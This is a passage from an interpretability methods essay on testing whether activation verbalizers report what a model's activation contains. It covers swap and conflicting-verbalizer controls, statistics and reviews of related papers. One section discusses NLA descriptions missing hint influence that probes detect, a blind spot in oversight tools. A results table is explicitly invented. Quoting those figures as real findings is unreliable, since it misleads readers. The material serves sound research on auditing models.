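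The names should be about equally long. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) swaps a model's activations between trials and matches the trials on length for the same reason.

The pairs can also be used to check the software. At the word "Captain", the two activations are identical because the model has not reached the name yet, so swapping them must leave the verbalizer's output unchanged if the verbalizer always picks the most likely token. Dingeto's artificial texts can be used in a similar way, because some of their facts come after the point where the activation is taken.

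For this pair, the question is always "What pet does the pirate have?" The word "pirate" suggests the answer "parrot". This flaw is easy to miss, but the conditions should expose it.

### The five conditions

1. Correct activation: the verbalizer receives the activation from Rusk's sentence.
2. Swapped activation: it receives the one from Vane's sentence, and nothing else in its prompt changes.
3. Uninformative activation: it receives one from the same sentence about a captain who appears in none of the stories.
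4. Text alone: a copy of the original model, which never saw the stories, reads Vane's sentence and the question, with no activation.
5. Conflicting verbalizer: Vane's activation goes to a second verbalizer, trained in the same way except that in its stories Vane has the parrot and Rusk has the hedgehog.

The conflicting verbalizer requires the most resources of any condition, but the swap is hard to interpret without it. If Vane's activation carries only his name, the ordinary verbalizer could still recall the hedgehog from the stories, and its answer would follow the swap perfectly even though the target had contributed nothing about pets. The conflicting verbalizer would recall a parrot from the name, so if it answers "hedgehog", the fact very probably came from the target. PersonaQA's shuffled facts rely on the same kind of conflict.

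Training on different stories may also change how often a verbalizer guesses "hedgehog", so the conflicting verbalizer needs its own run with an uninformative activation.

### Blind grading

The researcher cuts all the answers to the same length, shuffles them and gives them code numbers. For each answer, the grader sees the pair's two pets in random order and marks which one the answer names, or neither. The grader doesn't know the condition or which pet is correct.

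The grader also needs testing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a check on a model that used an NLA's description to pick the true account of a conversation from a list. With the nonsense word "zorblax" added to both the description and the true account, the model scored 0.976, where guessing gives 0.5, so its low scores elsewhere did not come from ignoring the descriptions. In the pet test, the researcher could mix in some handwritten answers whose correct marks are obvious.

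### Invented results for three verbalizers

The table shows how three verbalizers might perform. Each cell gives the number of answers, out of 100, that name the expected pet (such as the parrot), the surprising pet (such as the hedgehog), or neither.

| Condition | Guesses from the question | Recalls the stories itself | Reports the target's fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct activation | 84 / 2 / 14 | 86 / 3 / 11 | 85 / 4 / 11 |
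| Swapped activation | 82 / 3 / 15 | 12 / 74 / 14 | 14 / 70 / 16 |
| Uninformative activation | 83 / 2 / 15 | 80 / 3 / 17 | 79 / 3 / 18 |
| Text alone | 81 / 2 / 17 | 81 / 2 / 17 | 81 / 2 / 17 |
| Conflicting verbalizer | 85 / 1 / 14 | 84 / 3 / 13 | 21 / 62 / 17 |

With the correct activation, all three are right about 85 percent of the time. A researcher who tested only this condition could not tell them apart and might publish any of them as a success.

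The swap identifies the verbalizer that guesses. It still outputs "parrot" when the activation comes from Vane's sentence, and also when the captain is a stranger, so its 84 percent accuracy comes from the question. The other two switch to the surprising pet in most pairs, so their outputs depend on the activation. Only the conflicting verbalizer distinguishes these two. The version that recalls the stories goes back to "parrot", while the version that reports the target's fact still outputs "hedgehog" in 62 cases.

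### Testing the differences

The same 100 pairs appear in every condition, and some are easier than others. McNemar's test takes this into account by comparing each pair with itself. The researcher counts the pairs in which the surprising pet appears under one condition only. If the conditions make no difference, these pairs should split about evenly:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which the surprising pet appears only under one condition, and c is the number in which it appears only under the other. Pairs with the same result under both conditions are excluded.

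For the verbalizer that reports the target's fact, the surprising pet might appear only after the swap in 67 pairs, only with the correct activation in 1, under both in 3 and under neither in 29. Then χ² would be 66²/68, or about 64. For the verbalizer that guesses, the surprising pet might appear only after the swap in 2 pairs and only with the correct activation in 1. With only three pairs that differ, the researcher should use the exact version of the test, which calculates how often three coin tosses would split at least this unevenly. Three tosses always split at least 2 to 1, so the p-value is 1.

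The plan should name its two comparisons in advance: swapped against correct activation, and conflicting verbalizer against text alone. Li and colleagues compared verbalizers with their text-only baseline using McNemar's test and the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For two tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.025, and χ² has to exceed about 5. With the exact test, a significant result requires at least seven changed pairs, and if there are only seven, all must change in the same direction.

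In the second comparison, the verbalizer that reports the target's fact might name the surprising pet in 61 pairs where the text-only reader does not, while the reverse happens in 1 pair. That gives a χ² of about 58. For the verbalizer that recalls the stories, the split might be 3 to 2, which is no evidence of a difference.

The number of surprising pets fell from 70 to 62 with the conflicting verbalizer. If 15 pairs changed one way and 7 the other, the exact p-value is about 0.13, so the drop could be chance.

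The test treats the pairs as independent. Ten wordings of the sentence about Captain Rusk would not count as ten pairs, because a verbalizer that gets his pet right for one wording would probably get it right for all ten.

### What each pattern allows the researcher to conclude

| Pattern | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy is high, but the swap changes nothing | The answers do not depend on the activation. The question or the verbalizer's habits supply them. |
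| The answer follows the swap, but the conflicting verbalizer gives its own fact | The activation identifies the character, and the verbalizer supplies the pet. |
| The answer follows the swap, and the conflicting verbalizer still gives the target's fact | The target's activation supplies the pet. |
| The answer follows the swap, but a text-only reader does as well | The activation matters, but the readout adds nothing to the text. |
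| Neither pet appears often in any condition | The test supports no conclusion about what the activation contains. |

Even the third pattern does not make the pet privileged information, because the target would have named it if asked.

The last pattern can occur even when the activation contains information about the pet, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) show in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word, expecting each oracle to become especially good at naming its own model's secret. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35 percent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Yet probes could detect the word inside the oracles that failed to say it. An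 oracle that sees the same concept in all its training activations may learn to ignore it.

### Existing designs

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) reports the closest existing version of the activation swap. Its prompts require a step that the text does not state. In one, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so it should arrive at "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". The prompts form 1,200 pairs, each covering the same kind of fact about two different concepts.

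Their method, Concept Lens, ranks candidate concepts instead of generating free-form text. A technique related to the logit lens produces the first word of each candidate, and the model completes the candidate using the prompt. The method then runs the model on a fixed text that mentions the candidate to get a vector, and scores the candidate by how well that vector matches the activation.

In the swap test, Gong and colleagues merged the two candidate lists for each pair of prompts. They kept the merged list and the vectors fixed and changed only the activation. The table shows how often a prompt's correct concept was among the top ten candidates.

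| Model | Prompt's own activation | Partner's activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.0% | 4.2% |

The candidate list was the same both times, so it cannot explain the drop. But the list had at most 50 entries, and the right concept ranked first in only 5 to 13 percent of cases. The activation seems to have indicated the right general area more reliably than the exact concept.

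A head-to-head comparison gave clearer results. Each activation favoured its own concept over its partner's in 85.5 to 98.5 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Gong and colleagues also report that no pair passes after the swap, but this adds little evidence, because swapping the two activations reverses the result of every comparison. A pair could pass after the swap only if both of its comparisons had been wrong before.

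These results cover only the 98 to 204 pairs per model for which the method had already proposed both correct concepts. The prompts also differ in their whole description rather than in a single fact. An activation that carried only "gravity" and "light" might favour "black hole" even if the model never worked out the answer. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not represent the implied concepts at all.

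They did run something like a text-alone condition on a larger set of prompts, ranking candidates by how likely the model was to write them after reading the prompt. The activation-based ranking put the right concept in the top ten more often for all five models, but for three of them the advantage was under four percentage points. The activation-based method also took the best result from many layers, 26 of them for Llama-3.1-8B, while the text-based method produced only one ranking.

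Another way to rule out the text as the source of a readout is to keep the text the same and change the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with three models trained to keep different secret words. All three receive the same prompts, which contain none of the words, and a verbalizer trained on the original model describes their activations. The descriptions named another model's word at no more than 2.8 percent of positions. Since the same text led to three different answers, the verbalizer cannot simply have been reconstructing the text. Applying this to the pet test would mean training two target models on opposite stories and giving both the sentence about Captain Rusk.

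The choice of pairs also determines how demanding a test is. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a language model reads an NLA's description and picks the true account of a conversation from nine. To find out how much the list itself gives away, the paper repeats the test with a description from a different conversation. It calls the resulting score the floor, and measures the benefit of the right description like this:

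gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A gain of 1 means perfect performance, and 0 means the true account was no better than the false one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 0.73 when the false accounts came from other conversations, but only 0.12 when they were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed. A reader of the transcript scored almost perfectly on the altered copies. Swapping a pirate's activation for one from a cake recipe would be like the easier version and mostly test whether the readout gets the topic right.

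The floor matters because a scoring method can detect edited accounts even without the right description. One method scored 0.721 on reworded accounts, only slightly above the 0.699 it scored with the wrong conversation's description.

The same paper also tests whether a hint caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript does not settle. To find out, the author ran each question without the hint. On a set of general-knowledge questions, a linear probe on the activation separated answers caused by the hint from those that were not, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma-3-12B. But none of the 465 NLA descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. An auditor who relied on these descriptions would have missed information that a simple classifier could find. The descriptions all came from the position just before the answer, so descriptions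 of other positions might have mentioned the hint.

### Where the comparison with facilitated communication holds

The same logic applies to activation readouts, because here too the experimenter can give the two possible authors different information. Wheeler used mismatched pictures to do this when testing facilitators. With readouts, the experimenter can use the swapped activation and the conflicting verbalizer.

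Activations are much easier to test than people. The researcher can save Vane's activation and use an exact copy in every condition. The verbalizer starts each trial with no memory of earlier ones, whereas one of the Finnish facilitators had seen the pocket knife in earlier tests. It also receives only what the researcher puts in its prompt, while a facilitator might overhear the answer or glimpse the other picture.

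Test anxiety can't explain a verbalizer's failure. The wrong layer, the wrong token or a badly worded question might, but the researcher can change any of these, unlike a person's anxiety, and run the test again on fresh pairs.

Giving the two parties different information is harder with models than with people. A facilitator and a communicator have separate memories, so the experimenter only has to show them different pictures. A verbalizer that began as a copy of the target contains nearly all the same information as the target, so the researcher has to create the difference by training.

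### Where it fails

In a message-passing test, the experimenter asks a person to name an object they have seen, so there is a right answer and someone who may be trying to give it. An activation, by contrast, is a step in calculating the next token. The activation from Vane's sentence may encode his name, the sentence's grammar and several possible continuations, and nothing marks one of these as the intended message. The question "What does this activation mean?" may therefore have no single right answer, although "Can we tell from it which pet Vane has?" does.

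If a communicator types "ball" without help, we know they used what they saw. But an activation can contain the information that Vane has a hedgehog without any later layer using it. A verbalizer that reports the hedgehog would then describe the activation correctly but mislead us about why the model acted as it did.

### Why swapping is not enough

In the swap condition, the researcher changes only what the verbalizer receives. The target has already processed its sentence, and the verbalizer's output cannot affect the target's behaviour. The test therefore cannot show whether the target uses the fact.

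Swapping activations also leaves some doubt about what the original activation represents. Šekrst and Geld distinguish between a report that a state causes and a report that is about that state. Swapping can establish the first but may not establish the second. In their example, a state is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might represent Texas, just those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. Replacing it with an activation from a text about Chicago could change the readout whichever of these it represents. Better-chosen pairs, such as Dallas and a small Texan town, would narrow the possibilities but still not show what the model does with the state.

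To find that out, the researcher has to intervene on the target. They could give it Rusk's sentence followed by "At the shop he asked for", and insert Vane's activation at the end of Rusk's sentence. If the target then writes about hedgehog food instead of birdseed, the inserted activation has changed its behaviour.

This experiment needs controls of its own. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) first puts an activation's original value back and checks that the model's prediction stays the same. It also reports the effect on an internal readout separately from the effect on the output. Any foreign activation might disturb the model, so *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* swaps activations between trials with the same level of confidence as well as between trials with different levels. The same-level swaps measure the disturbance alone. For Captain Rusk, the equivalent control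 would be to swap in an activation from another character who has a parrot.

If the readout changes but the behaviour does not, the target may not use the fact, or it may have recovered the parrot from Rusk's name, which still appears earlier in the sentence. If the behaviour changes but the readout does not, the verbalizer has missed something that the target uses. Even if both change, the pet may not be the reason, because Vane's activation also carries his name, and later layers could look up the hedgehog from that.

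A more precise intervention changes only one concept. Gong and colleagues removed the vector for a concept, such as "black hole", from the activation and added the vector for a paired concept. They counted a success when the paired concept's answer entered the model's ten most likely next tokens and the original answer dropped out. This happened in 16 to 59 percent of trials, depending on the model and the lens, compared with less than 2 percent for random vectors of the same size. Adding the new concept without removing the old one worked less often. In the successful trials, the model's answer evidently depended on something close to the named concept. But the experimenters chose both concepts from the answer key, so these trials don't show that a readout would have found them.
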